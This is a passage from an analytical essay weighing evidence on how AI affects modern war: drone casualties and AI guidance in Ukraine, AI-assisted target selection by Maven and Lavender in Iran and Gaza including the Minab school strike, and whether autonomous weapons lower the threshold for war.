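Combining these totals with the French shares gives a rough idea of how much drones added. Weapons other than drones caused at least 95,000 Russian casualties in 2022 and at least 84,000 in 2025. Drones caused fewer than 11,000 in 2022 and up to 334,000 in 2025. On these numbers, drones mostly added to the toll of other weapons. But Russia also sent far more infantry into assaults, and without drones, artillery might have killed many of those men.

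The total then fell slightly after 2024, as AI guidance was spreading. The guidance may still have had an effect, but soldiers had also become harder to find, which could have hidden it. Even so, the Ukrainian figures, which probably overstate casualties, show no jump that AI could explain.

Drones may make a wound more likely to be fatal, because they attack the vehicles that would collect the wounded. The chief doctor of a military hospital in Kharkiv told Reuters that evacuation now takes more than three days on average, although treatment within the first hour often decides whether a soldier lives. Ukraine now sends ground robots to fetch some of the wounded.

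Euromaidan Press estimates that of every 100 Russian soldiers killed or wounded, 25 died in 2022 and 67 die in 2026. But General Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, estimated about 110,000 Russian deaths among 416,550 casualties in 2025, or about 26 per 100, which is close to the 2022 figure. Uppsala's cautious count of at least 94,700 deaths across both sides in 2025 also gives little support to an estimate of 182,000 Russian deaths alone. Slow evacuation almost certainly increases deaths, but these figures don't show by how many.

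### How soldiers have adapted

Both armies have spread out, as armies under heavier fire did in earlier wars. Drones threaten anything that moves in a strip soldiers call the kill zone, which reached 15 to 25 kilometres from the front line by May 2026, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine’s Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026). Neither side could gather a large force within 30 kilometres of the front. Russian infantry mostly advanced in groups of one to three, creeping between Ukrainian positions. Crews hid their tanks under netting and used them as artillery. Ukraine claimed to have knocked out 3,678 Russian tanks in 2024 but only 1,813 in 2025, largely because Russia sent fewer of them forward.

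Russia lost an average of 316 soldiers per square kilometre captured in Donetsk in early 2026, up from about 120 a year earlier, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russian recruit reaches the front. Thirty minutes later, the drones find him*. But ISW's figures for the whole front show that Russia was advancing at only a third to a half of its earlier pace, which would produce most or all of that rise even if the number of casualties stayed the same. The rise therefore shows how well drones stop an advance, but it doesn't show that they are killing more people.

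That article's title refers to a claim by CIA director John Ratcliffe that new Russian recruits survive 20 to 30 minutes at the front. He made the claim at a defence industry summit, while Washington was negotiating for access to Ukrainian drone technology. The figure may be true of some assault groups, but it can't describe the Russian army as a whole, which has several hundred thousand men in Ukraine and was losing about 1,140 a day.

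Both sides also looked for ways round jamming that don't need AI. They moved their drones to new radio frequencies, and from 2024 they flew many of them on fibre-optic cable. Each of these drones unwinds a hair-thin glass fibre that carries video and commands, so there is no radio link to jam. The pilot keeps control until impact and can follow soldiers down a stairwell into a basement, where a radio-controlled drone would lose its signal. But the spool is heavy, so the drone carries less explosive, and the fibre snags on trees. Pilots have to fly slowly through woods, where soldiers have shot down such drones with shotguns. Ranges were typically 15 to 25 kilometres in January 2026, and Molloy cites reports of 40 to 50 kilometres since then.

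The share of drones in Ukraine's National Guard that fly on cables has grown from about a fifth to 70 per cent, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). CSIS compares AI-guided drones with radio-controlled drones that often lose their link, but an army without AI would put many of its drones on cables. Cable drones are therefore often the right comparison, and the gain from AI over them is probably much smaller than fivefold. The gain would be largest where cables work badly, as in forests and at long range.

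Drones also intercept other drones. An interceptor costs $1,000 to $5,000, far less than an air-defence missile, and Ukraine's defence ministry claims its forces intercepted 33,686 Russian drones in March 2026. Both sides also try to kill drone pilots. Over 24 hours in May, Ukrainian forces attacked 117 places from which Russians launched drones.

By spring 2026 Ukraine had used these methods to reopen parts of the battlefield. It attacked Russian drone crews and air defences first, then sent in armoured vehicles, which in March got as far as 19 kilometres behind earlier Russian positions. ISW thinks this would have been impossible a year earlier. The kill zone may therefore be temporary, ending wherever one side gains control of the air just above the ground.

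### AI guidance since June 2025

Stepanenko judged in June 2025 that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale and that talk of an immediate revolution was premature. That was reasonable at the time. Ukraine had started buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a per cent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Both armies had run into trouble with image recognition and were using more cable-controlled drones instead.

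The judgement is now out of date, especially for attacks well behind the front. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates the large-scale use of AI targeting to 2025 for short-range FPV drones and 2026 for medium-range drones. The best-documented case is the Hornet, an American-made fixed-wing drone with a range of at least 150 kilometres. Ukraine used more than 10,000 of them in the three months to September 2026, and most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting, according to an anonymous defence source quoted in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026). The article doesn't make clear how often a person approved the target.

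Ten thousand Hornets are less than 2 per cent of the drones Ukraine would use in three months at its 2025 rate of more than 200,000 a month. But Hornets target fuel trucks and supply vehicles far from the front, and losing those can stop an attack without killing many soldiers. Russian military bloggers largely credit the Hornet's AI and its Starlink satellite connection for Ukraine's success against Russian supply routes. ISW agrees that new weapons such as the Hornet gave Ukraine an advantage in these medium-range strikes. It attributes Ukraine's wider battlefield gains to several causes, including better planning, more drones and strikes on air defences, and says Russia's loss of Starlink in February 2026 also helped.

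Human operators still do much of the work. The Ukrainian news agency UNN reported in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (September 2026) that AI helped drones navigate and recognise targets under jamming but could not yet fully replace the operator. Some Russian bloggers fear that Ukraine may be able to fully automate the Hornet drone sometime between December 2026 and March 2027.

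## Tempo: AI-assisted target selection in Gaza and Iran

Guidance software steers a drone over the last few hundred metres of its flight. Officers use decision-support systems earlier, when they are choosing what to attack. These systems mainly affect tempo, the rate at which a force finds, decides on and strikes targets.

Tempo is the number of targets an army strikes in a given period, which is different from how quickly it strikes each one. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson describes a fast strike in Ukraine after Russia's 2022 invasion. American analysts spotted what they took for a Russian mobile missile launcher and told the Ukrainians, who hit it 18 minutes later. An army that manages one such strike a week still has a low tempo, while one that spends two days on each target but works on 600 at once can strike 300 a day.

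An army that strikes more targets also makes more mistakes, even if its error rate stays the same. If 2 per cent of targets are mistakes, an army that strikes 20 targets a day makes about three mistakes a week, while one that strikes 340 a day makes about 48.

### How Maven turns data into strikes

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to sort through drone footage from the Middle East. Google worked on it at first but left after more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter of protest, and the data company Palantir took over. Its product, the Maven Smart System, now has more than 25,000 accounts across the US military. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes most of the steps:

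1. The system merges radar signals, satellite and drone pictures, intercepted communications and other data into one map.
2. Image-recognition software marks objects in the pictures, such as vehicles and missile launchers.
3. Officers ask for a list of targets of a certain type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and the system ranks them by importance.
4. For each target, the system finds the unit best placed to attack and suggests a weapon and a direction of approach.
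5. An officer approves or rejects the strike.
6. After the attack, the system goes through the damage reports and produces a new list within minutes.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said that commanders used to consult eight or nine separate systems for targeting. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that planning for about 1,000 targets in the second Gulf War took 50 to 100 people six months, whereas in Iran one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. That would make each planner more than a thousand times as productive. But Palantir sells the software, and Sankar's comparison leaves out the years that analysts had already spent compiling lists of Iranian targets.

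Accounts also differ on what the newest part of the system does. In late 2024 Palantir added Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, says Claude has a smaller role, scanning and summarising documents. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic, which refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and brought in OpenAI and other companies.

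The image recognition was poor for years. Manson says Microsoft once gave up on finer categories and had its software label only "people" and "vehicles", which doesn't distinguish a fighter from a child. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in one US Army corps correctly identified tanks 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent. The software has surely improved since, but errors can also build up between steps, as Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points out in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*. If four programs each get 95 per cent of cases right, and each relies on the one before, only about 81 per cent of cases come through all four without an error, and people have to catch the errors in the rest.

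### The campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, by the White House's count, or about 340 a day. These figures don't include Israel's strikes.

Airwars, a British organisation that tracks civilian deaths, estimates in *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) that the two countries together hit about 4,000 targets in the first 100 hours. The American-led coalition against Islamic State hit just over 3,000 in its first six months. Airwars also says that air forces rarely claimed more than 250 targets in a day before October 2023.

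These comparisons are rough because armies sometimes report targets, sometimes strikes and sometimes bombs. One target may take several strikes, each of which may use several bombs. The Israeli figure for Iran is also partly extrapolated from the first day.

The pace fell after the opening days, but not by much. American forces hit just over 2,000 targets in the first four days, about 500 a day, and then averaged about 320 a day for the next 34. The pace fell more sharply in Israel's attack on Hezbollah in Lebanon in September 2024, from 1,600 targets on the first day to 280 on a day later that week.

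Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, a critical commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus. "Supported" could mean that software found the target, or only that an officer looked at it on Maven's map. Albergotti's sources say the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. Air bases, factories and barracks don't move, and most in Iran were probably on American target lists long before the war. AI may therefore have raised the tempo in Iran more by speeding up planning than by finding new targets.

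HRANA, an Iranian human rights group, had counted more than 1,100 civilian deaths by 4 March. That count covers only the first five days, so it can't be compared with the 13,000 targets of the longer period. The American military has admitted very little. In May its commander in the region, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress that his staff had looked into 39 incidents from a New York Times article and that only one, the attack on a school in Minab, matched an American strike.

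### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Weapons experts identified fragments as parts of American Tomahawk cruise missiles. The school had just told parents to collect their children because the war had started, and most families had half an hour or less to get there.

Airwars (2026) puts the death toll at 157 to 168, including at least 123 children, and has identified 157 of the dead by name. In April the local prosecutor lowered the official count from 168 to a final figure of 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a driver, a pharmacy technician and an unborn child. Earlier reports gave figures of 175 and higher. About 40 per cent of the bodies were unidentifiable at first because of the explosions, which may explain why the early counts were too high. The prosecutor's reduction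 is fairly credible because Iran had reason to exaggerate the toll.

The school building had once belonged to a naval base of the Revolutionary Guards, part of Iran's armed forces, but by 2016 a wall separated it from the base. Officers at US Central Command took the target coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data that still showed the building as military, according to people briefed on the inquiry. The school had a website with photographs of its pupils, and satellite pictures showed playground markings. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an American analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but investigators found that others missed the analyst's note because the military's systems were not connected.

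Albergotti's sources, former officers and people familiar with the campaign, blame the people who maintained the target list. They say a base like this would have been on a list that the military built over decades and its lawyers reviewed. Officials also told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Klare, however, writes that the site was on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, though he too calls AI's role unclear. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site and had not properly verified it. The mission called the attack reckless and a war crime, according to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). The Pentagon had still not published its own findings.

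If the building was on an old list, AI did not put it there. The high tempo could still have affected the last check, which reviewers normally make 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Spending half an hour on each of the first day's 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or 63 people working one eight-hour shift, which the US military could easily staff. But half an hour with a current satellite picture might not have been enough. As Albergotti points out, reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the site was a base unless they compared the picture with older ones. A web search would have been more useful, and software could run one for every target on the list.

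Similar mistakes happened at a much lower tempo. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, cites a 2015 American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 American strike that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. So we can't conclude from Minab alone that a high tempo makes mistakes more likely per target.

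It does show that a fast campaign can move on to many more targets before the military corrects its mistakes. The military took about a week to complete its first reviews of the strike. At 340 targets a day, that is about 2,400 more targets, some possibly from the same faulty database. The Defense Intelligence Agency normally follows with a fuller review of all the intelligence, but it had not begun one by early July, while strikes on Iran continued, according to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). Sources told CNN that Central Command had also restricted access to interviews that might have helped other officers avoid the same error. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the usual review.

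### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Israel began using AI to find targets in Gaza before the 2023 war. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of its armed forces, said that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year there, and that a new system produced 100 a day during the fighting in May 2021.

The most detailed reports on these systems come from Yuval Abraham, an Israeli journalist who writes for the magazine +972. The Gospel recommends buildings as targets. Lavender, which Abraham described in April 2024 after speaking to six Israeli intelligence officers, compared data on Gaza's residents with data on known militants and scored each resident on how likely they were to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. At one point it had marked up to 37,000 people.

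The officers told Abraham that the army had checked a sample of several hundred names, found the system right about 90 per cent of the time, and then let officers rely on it for junior militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly checking that the target was a man. Other software alerted the army when marked men came home, and the air force often bombed them there, with their families. Early in the war, according to two of the officers, the army accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant.

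Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each would take about 206 working hours, compared with 37,000 hours at an hour each. If the sample's error rate held across the list, about 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked, though the army did not attack everyone on it.

The Israeli army denied much of this. It said it doesn't use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, that Lavender is only a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts examine each target independently. In a statement quoted in Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026), it calls its systems "merely tools for analysts". Both sides agree that people approved the strikes but disagree about how much those people checked. Abraham's sources are anonymous, but there are six of them and they describe the procedure in detail. The army has described its rules but hasn't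 shown how officers applied them.

### Whether more targets mean more strikes

The argument that a higher tempo kills more civilians has three steps: AI produces more targets, more targets lead to more strikes, and more strikes kill more civilians. The evidence for the first step is good for Gaza but weaker for Iran, as the old target lists suggest.

More targets lead to more strikes only if a shortage of targets was holding an air force back. Roughly,

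strikes per day = the smaller of (targets approved per day) and (targets that aircraft and missiles can attack per day)

Software increases the number of targets a military can identify much more than the number it can strike. It can't build Tomahawk missiles or shorten the flight from Israel to Tehran. Israel already had the Gospel, an AI system that recommends targets, when it fought Iran for 12 days in June 2025, but it claimed to have struck only 900 targets, or 75 a day. In Gaza, which borders Israel, it had claimed about 480 a day.

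The shortage of targets in Gaza seems to have been real. Airwars cites +972's finding that before October 2023, attacking 100 to 200 targets a day would have left the Israeli air force with nothing of military value to hit. The Gospel removed that limit, but Kochavi said that in May 2021 Israel attacked only half of the 100 targets it generated each day.

How much to bomb is also a political decision. The United States already had Maven in the spring of 2025, when it bombed the Houthis in Yemen for 52 days and hit a little more than 1,000 targets, about 19 a day. A year later it hit about 340 a day in Iran. Iran is far larger than Yemen and has many more military sites, and the war there had wider aims. The software made the higher pace easier, but it can't explain why Washington wanted to hit more targets each day.

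Shereshevsky (2026) argues in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, that AI could make war far more destructive even if every strike is legal, an argument he developed with Yuval Shany. The laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but don't require them, and armies have always left many such targets alone, partly because they lacked the staff to find and plan for them all. An army that could find 100 lawful targets a year might now find 50 a day. If its leaders hate the enemy enough to want to hit everything the law allows, a lack of staff no longer stops them. Shereshevsky presents this as theory and leaves open whether an army without AI targeting systems would have destroyed much less.

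A higher tempo seems more likely to add strikes than only to move them forward in time. At the pace of the Yemen campaign, hitting 13,000 targets would have taken nearly two years, and a government expecting to bomb for that long would probably have settled for a shorter list. If it would have fought on until it had hit them all, speed shortens the campaign without adding strikes. That might save lives, because a fast campaign gives the enemy no time to rebuild and may end the war sooner. The Iran war offers little support for this, since American strikes were still going on in July.

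### Whether more strikes mean more civilian deaths

The number of civilians killed is the number of targets struck multiplied by the average number of civilians killed per target. Proponents of AI targeting argue that it can lower the second number by making strikes more precise. Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, who led Maven in its early years, thought that American forces had excellent weapons but too little information about where to aim them. The Pentagon's own records partly support him. In 2015 American forces struck a building in Ramadi, Iraq, after seeing a man drag an "unknown heavy object" into it. The New York Times reports that the object was a child, who died in the strike. Better image recognition might have prevented that, and software that compares old and new satellite pictures might have saved the school in Minab. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski,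 2022) examines how armies could use AI for this purpose.

The United States hit about 18 times as many targets a day in Iran as in Yemen. For daily civilian deaths to stay the same, greater precision would have to cut civilian deaths per target by 94 per cent.

Airwars' figures allow a rough check. The table divides civilian deaths by the targets that armies claimed to have hit.

| Campaign | Targets per day | Civilians killed | Deaths per 100 targets |
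|---|---|---|---|
| US in Yemen, 2025 | 19 | 258 or more | 26 |
| Israel in Iran, June 2025 | 75 | over 200 | 22 |
| Israel in Gaza, first month | 480 | over 6,000 | 42 |
| US and Israel in Iran, first 100 hours | 1,000 | over 1,100 | 28 |
| Israel in Lebanon, first day | 1,600 | 271 or more | 17 |

The Gaza row is calculated as if the pace of the first 23 days lasted the whole month. The death count for Iran in 2026 comes from HRANA, and the others come from Airwars. Most of these death counts are minimums, and the armies may define "target" differently.

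Across these campaigns the tempo varies by a factor of more than 80, while deaths per target vary by a factor of about 2.5. If haste led to many more errors, one would expect faster campaigns to kill more civilians per target, but they did not clearly do so. Nor is there any sign of a fall of 94 per cent. Civilian deaths rose roughly in line with the number of targets. Five campaigns in such different places can't prove much, and Airwars warns against predicting deaths from the number of bombs, because population density, the rules for accepting civilian deaths and the quality of intelligence all matter. But on this evidence tempo is the larger worry, and precision has not come close to offsetting its effect.

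Better detection can also find people whom soldiers would otherwise have missed. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a night in October 2019 when American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that American observers had overlooked, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two of the men inside died, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press, but the military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, the software correctly found a vehicle and the commander wrongly took it for a threat.

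Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. He claims in his headline that civilian deaths rose when the military introduced AI, but the places and intensity of the fighting also changed, which weakens the evidence that AI caused the rise.

In Gaza, people decided how many civilian deaths the army would accept. Abraham does not blame the software alone. As quoted in Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death*, he argues that AI let Israel achieve "the effective results of carpet bombing" while keeping the legitimacy of a data-based campaign. With the same software but a limit of one civilian death per junior militant, the army would have killed far fewer people.

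### How readily officers accept a recommendation

Many critics expect officers to show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendations too readily. Psychologists have also found the opposite, algorithm aversion, in which people distrust a machine even when it is right, especially if the stakes are high. Shereshevsky points out that legal scholars often assume automation bias and overlook algorithm aversion, though there is almost no evidence for either in targeting.

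He tested the assumption in an experiment with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants decided whether to approve strikes after learning that the information came from either human intelligence officers or a decision-support system. They were more willing to approve a strike when the source was human, especially when the strike would harm many civilians. When participants got more detail about the target, the difference disappeared. The researchers found no automation bias.

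This is a single study, and Shereshevsky asks readers to treat it with caution. No lives were at stake in the experiment, and participants didn't have hundreds of other targets waiting. Officers may also grow used to a system that has usually been right. Still, the study is better evidence than most of the confident claims on the other side.

If the reports about Lavender are accurate, the officers spent 20 seconds on a name because the army had allowed them to rely on the list, whatever they privately thought of it. This experiment could not have detected that. A person who distrusts the machine can still approve its recommendations if there is no time to check them or if superiors keep asking for more targets. At Minab, officers seem to have trusted an old database entry made by people.

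Records of real strikes could show whether officers check AI recommendations less carefully, and whether those strikes go wrong more often. The United States may not have such records. A military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether specific airstrikes had used AI, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026).

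## Whether war becomes more frequent when fewer soldiers are at risk

Faster targeting adds strikes to a war that has already begun. Many critics of autonomous weapons worry that such weapons will also add wars. Their argument has four steps:

1. Leaders avoid some wars because they expect to lose soldiers.
2. Machines that fight in place of soldiers reduce those losses.
3. Leaders will therefore use force more often.
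4. The extra wars may kill more people than the machines save.

Whether more frequent wars would cancel the lives saved depends on whose deaths the machines prevent. Suppose a war kills 1,000 of the attacker's soldiers and 9,000 other people. Machines that save 900 of those soldiers would cut the toll from 10,000 to 9,100, and about 10 per cent more wars of this kind would cancel the gain. If both armies used machines and few civilians lived nearby, the toll might fall by 90 per cent, and wars would have to become ten times as frequent to cancel the reduction.

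Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that autonomous weapons would make war more frequent even if they obeyed basic military ethics and killed no more civilians than human soldiers would. In their view, a strong state could invade a weak one with less opposition at home, and evenly matched states would start more small fights that could grow into large ones. Better software would make this worse, because a more capable machine replaces more soldiers. They propose that governments never send autonomous weapons into combat without troops alongside them, deliberately keeping some people in danger to discourage war.

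### Whether casualties restrain leaders

Fear of casualties is only one of several restraints on war, and many wars that would kill almost none of the attacker's soldiers never happen. Wood (2022), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Force Short of War*, points out that the United States could bombard the Bahamas or Barbados into surrender without losing anyone, but political, economic and moral concerns hold it back. His examples also include Grenada, though the United States did invade it in 1983 and lost 19 soldiers.

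Wood adds that governments unmoved by those other costs are usually unmoved by their own dead too, and gives Russia as the example. He was writing in the first year of the full-scale war in Ukraine, and the evidence for his claim has since become much stronger. More than 700,000 Russian troops had died by late September 2026, according to Meduza's *More than 700,000 Russian troops died in the war in Ukraine* (2026). Meduza and Mediazona, two independent Russian news outlets, based this estimate, which includes missing soldiers, on a database that hackers took from Russia's statistics agency. The Irish Times' *Russia loses almost half a million lives in war on Ukraine* (2026) gives a lower figure from the agency's data, and the missing may explain part of the gap. Barrett's *Estimates of Russians killed in Ukraine surpass all combined US war deaths* (2026) notes that the higher estimate exceeds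 all American war deaths since the First World War. Russia was still attacking in November, when Ukraine's count of Russian losses, which may include the wounded, reached a monthly record of 68,104 (EconoTimes, *Ukraine Estimates Record 68,104 Russian Personnel Losses in November*, 2026).

The United States, by contrast, decided to leave Somalia after 18 of its soldiers died in Mogadishu in 1993. Russia has lost nearly 40,000 times as many in Ukraine. The two governments differ, but the stakes did too, since Somalia mattered little to Washington. In Vietnam, the United States kept fighting until about 58,000 Americans had died.

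Russia's persistence in Ukraine shows that heavy losses do not always make a government stop fighting. It is weaker evidence on whether expected losses can keep a government from starting a war, because Moscow seems to have expected Ukraine's government to collapse quickly. Nobody knows whether President Putin would have invaded if he had foreseen 700,000 deaths. The Kremlin has also been careful about whom it sends to fight, relying mostly on paid volunteers and prisoners after a call-up of 300,000 reservists in 2022 drove many men abroad.

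Even a government that doesn't care how many soldiers die can run out of them. Machines would ease that shortage, so they could help such a government fight longer or start another war. In a country like the United States, machines would mainly reduce domestic opposition to war.

### What officers and voters say they would do

The most direct evidence comes from experiments about remotely piloted drones, which keep soldiers out of danger as autonomous weapons do. Lin-Greenberg (2019), in *Remote Controlled Restraint*, asked 78 officers at US Air Force colleges about a hypothetical rival that was developing chemical weapons. Each officer read about a plan to destroy the production site with ground forces, crewed bombers or drones, and said whether to launch it. All were told that the enemy had a 50 per cent chance of attacking the force and that the mission had a moderate chance of success.

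Lin-Greenberg also asked 1,609 American adults whether they approved of such a plan, this time varying the chance of success as well as the weapon.

| Force in the plan | Officers who would launch | Public approval, low chance of success | Public approval, high chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground forces | 8% | 16% | 53% |
| Crewed bombers | 31% | 20% | 61% |
| Drones | 63% | 40% | 77% |

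Two of the 25 officers in the ground-force group would send ground forces, while 17 of the 27 in the drone group would send drones. The groups are small, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a gap this wide is very unlikely to be due to chance. A third of the drone group gave the low risk to American forces as their reason. In the ground-force group, 60 per cent thought the mission too risky or too likely to fail.

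Replacing ground forces with drones raised public approval by about 24 percentage points, while raising the chance of success from low to high added about 37. AI might therefore make force more attractive mainly by making it more likely to work, which would lower the threshold for war even if just as many soldiers were at risk.

Other experiments cast doubt on the public's preference for drones. In an earlier test with 303 people, Lin-Greenberg asked whether the United States should launch the operation, and the type of force made no significant difference. Walsh and Schulzke's *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* had found that drones affect public support, though in "nuanced" ways. But people may draw conclusions about a conflict from the choice of weapon, such as that the area was unusually dangerous for troops. McDonald and Walsh's *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of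 Force* (2020) repeated the design but led participants to believe that the weather had decided between drones and ground troops. Support was then no higher for drones than for ground troops.

Lin-Greenberg partly avoided this problem by giving every group the same odds of an enemy attack. His result for officers is harder to dismiss, because they had professional reasons to think about risk. Still, officers at a staff college don't decide whether their country goes to war, and bombing one factory is a much smaller step than starting a war.

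### Uses of force that put no one at risk

According to Lin-Greenberg, Iran rarely violated Pakistan's airspace when it had only crewed aircraft. After it built up a drone fleet, it sent several drones across the border in 2017, and Pakistan shot one down. He cautiously infers that drones made Iran willing to fly missions it would not have risked with pilots. In *The Remote Revolution* (2025), he extends the argument to other crises and concludes that drones lead states to use force more readily, but that the resulting clashes are less likely to escalate, partly because states tend to react mildly when they lose a drone.

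Low risk to soldiers can also remove a legal restraint. The War Powers Resolution, a 1973 American law, requires the president to withdraw forces from "hostilities" after 60 days unless Congress approves. In 2025 the Trump administration began attacking boats that it said were carrying drugs. A senior official told the Washington Examiner (*Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements to be regulated*) that the law didn't apply because the strikes came largely from drones and the boats' crews were too far away to endanger any American. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, objected in the Daily Herald that on this reading, drone or long-range attacks on people who cannot shoot back would never count as hostilities.

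POGO, an American watchdog group, traces the reasoning to the Obama administration's 2011 air campaign in Libya. FCNL (2026), a Quaker lobby group, says that administration also cited the limited risk to American forces. But many of the aircraft over Libya carried pilots. A president can make the argument whenever the enemy is too weak to hit back, and drones make that situation more common.

The boat strikes fit the lower-threshold argument well, but they don't show that the government would have held back without drones. The number of conflicts between states is even weaker evidence. It doubled from four to eight in 2025, but half of the eight were part of the regional fighting that followed the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023. The attackers in that fighting fought mostly from the air and lost few of their own people, which is consistent with the argument, but they largely used missiles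 and piloted aircraft, which they had owned for decades.

### Whether more intervention would be a bad thing

Some supporters of the new weapons accept that the weapons will make the use of force more common, and welcome it. An essay from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, argues that the states defending international order are too hesitant to act. On this view, cheaper and more precise intervention would let them stop aggressors they now leave alone and might deter others from attacking, so there could be fewer wars. But aggressors can buy the weapons too, and the essay doesn't explain why the states defending international order would gain more from them.

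Wood's example is Rwanda, where a genocide killed at least 500,000 people in about 100 days in 1994. Outside powers did little, which he attributes to the American deaths in Somalia the year before. Bill Clinton, then president, later estimated that intervention could have saved 300,000 lives. Wood concludes that almost all the wars that autonomous weapons make more likely would be humanitarian. However, his example supports the critics' first premise. If a few deaths in Mogadishu could stop the United States from intervening in Rwanda, fear of casualties has presumably stopped it from starting some bad wars too.

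Autonomous weapons might also have been of little use in Rwanda. Wood suggests that, to protect civilians, machines should attack only people who wear an enemy uniform, carry a visible weapon and are standing up. Many of the killers in Rwanda were militiamen and neighbours in ordinary clothes.

Wood's proposal for Ukraine is more convincing. NATO countries didn't send troops because they feared a war with Russia, but they could send weapons that need few operators to an army that Russia greatly outnumbered. He calls this "force short of war". Something close to it has since happened, with machines taking the place of a direct clash between nuclear-armed states. Ukraine has used the American-made Hornet, and this has not brought the United States into the war.

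Philosophers also discuss the lower threshold using just-war theory, which sets conditions for going to war. One condition is proportionality, meaning that the good a war does must outweigh the harm. Another is last resort, which requires leaders to try reasonable alternatives first. Critics say autonomous weapons weaken both conditions by making war look easy. Some just-war theorists find this imprecise because proportionality applies to one war at a time, and nobody can add up the harm of future wars that may never happen. They agree that a leader who skips negotiations because machines make war easy breaks the rule of last resort, but they blame the leader rather than the weapon. These are fair points about the theory, but wars could still become more frequent even if autonomous weapons violated no principle of just war.

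Wood also objects that the critics' reasoning would rule out body armour and field medics, which also reduce losses. The difference is one of degree, but it matters because body armour still leaves soldiers in danger, so a president who sends them has to defend the risk to voters. The legal argument for the boat strikes works only when the danger is close to zero.

### Where the violence goes instead

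Even if remote weapons protect one side's soldiers, its enemies may look for other people to kill. Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, derives this from a common theory of why wars happen. Fighting harms both sides, so two states would do better to agree at once on the settlement they would reach after a war. They often can't, because each is unsure how strong the other is and how much it is willing to suffer, and both have reason to bluff. They find out by fighting, which makes them suffer. A government that risks only machines shows its strength but reveals little about its resolve, and may even seem not to care much. Gartzke therefore expects fighting to become more frequent but less decisive, and to last longer.

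The weaker side gains little by destroying machines that a factory can replace. With no soldiers in reach, it must either give in or attack people elsewhere, such as political leaders, allies or civilians. If both sides have robot armies, the side whose robots lose can still refuse to surrender. The winner can then bomb the loser's factories and, if that fails, its people. Gartzke cites the Second World War as a precedent. Britain and the United States entered it with heavy bombers, hoping to avoid another slaughter in the trenches, but the crews could rarely hit precise targets, and both air forces ended up bombing cities.

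The political scientist Amy Zegart expects remote weapons to make threats more believable, according to Stanford FSI's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*. A state with armed drones can keep fighting for years, so an enemy without them may give in sooner. She may be right, but having drones shows only that a government can keep fighting, not that it would do so once the enemy started killing its citizens.

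Gartzke's claim about civilians remains mostly theory. Ukraine doesn't test it well, because Russia bombs Ukrainian cities while it can still attack hundreds of thousands of Ukrainian soldiers. He is also less sure about the number of wars than his summary suggests. In one passage he expects automation mainly to change where wars are fought, because states facing a clearly superior robot army would concede without a war, while powerful states would use force in places where they would not previously have risked soldiers' lives. If enemies did respond by attacking civilians at home, voters would stop seeing remote war as without risk to themselves, and leaders would regain some of their old reasons for caution.

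## Why nuclear weapons have not been used since 1945

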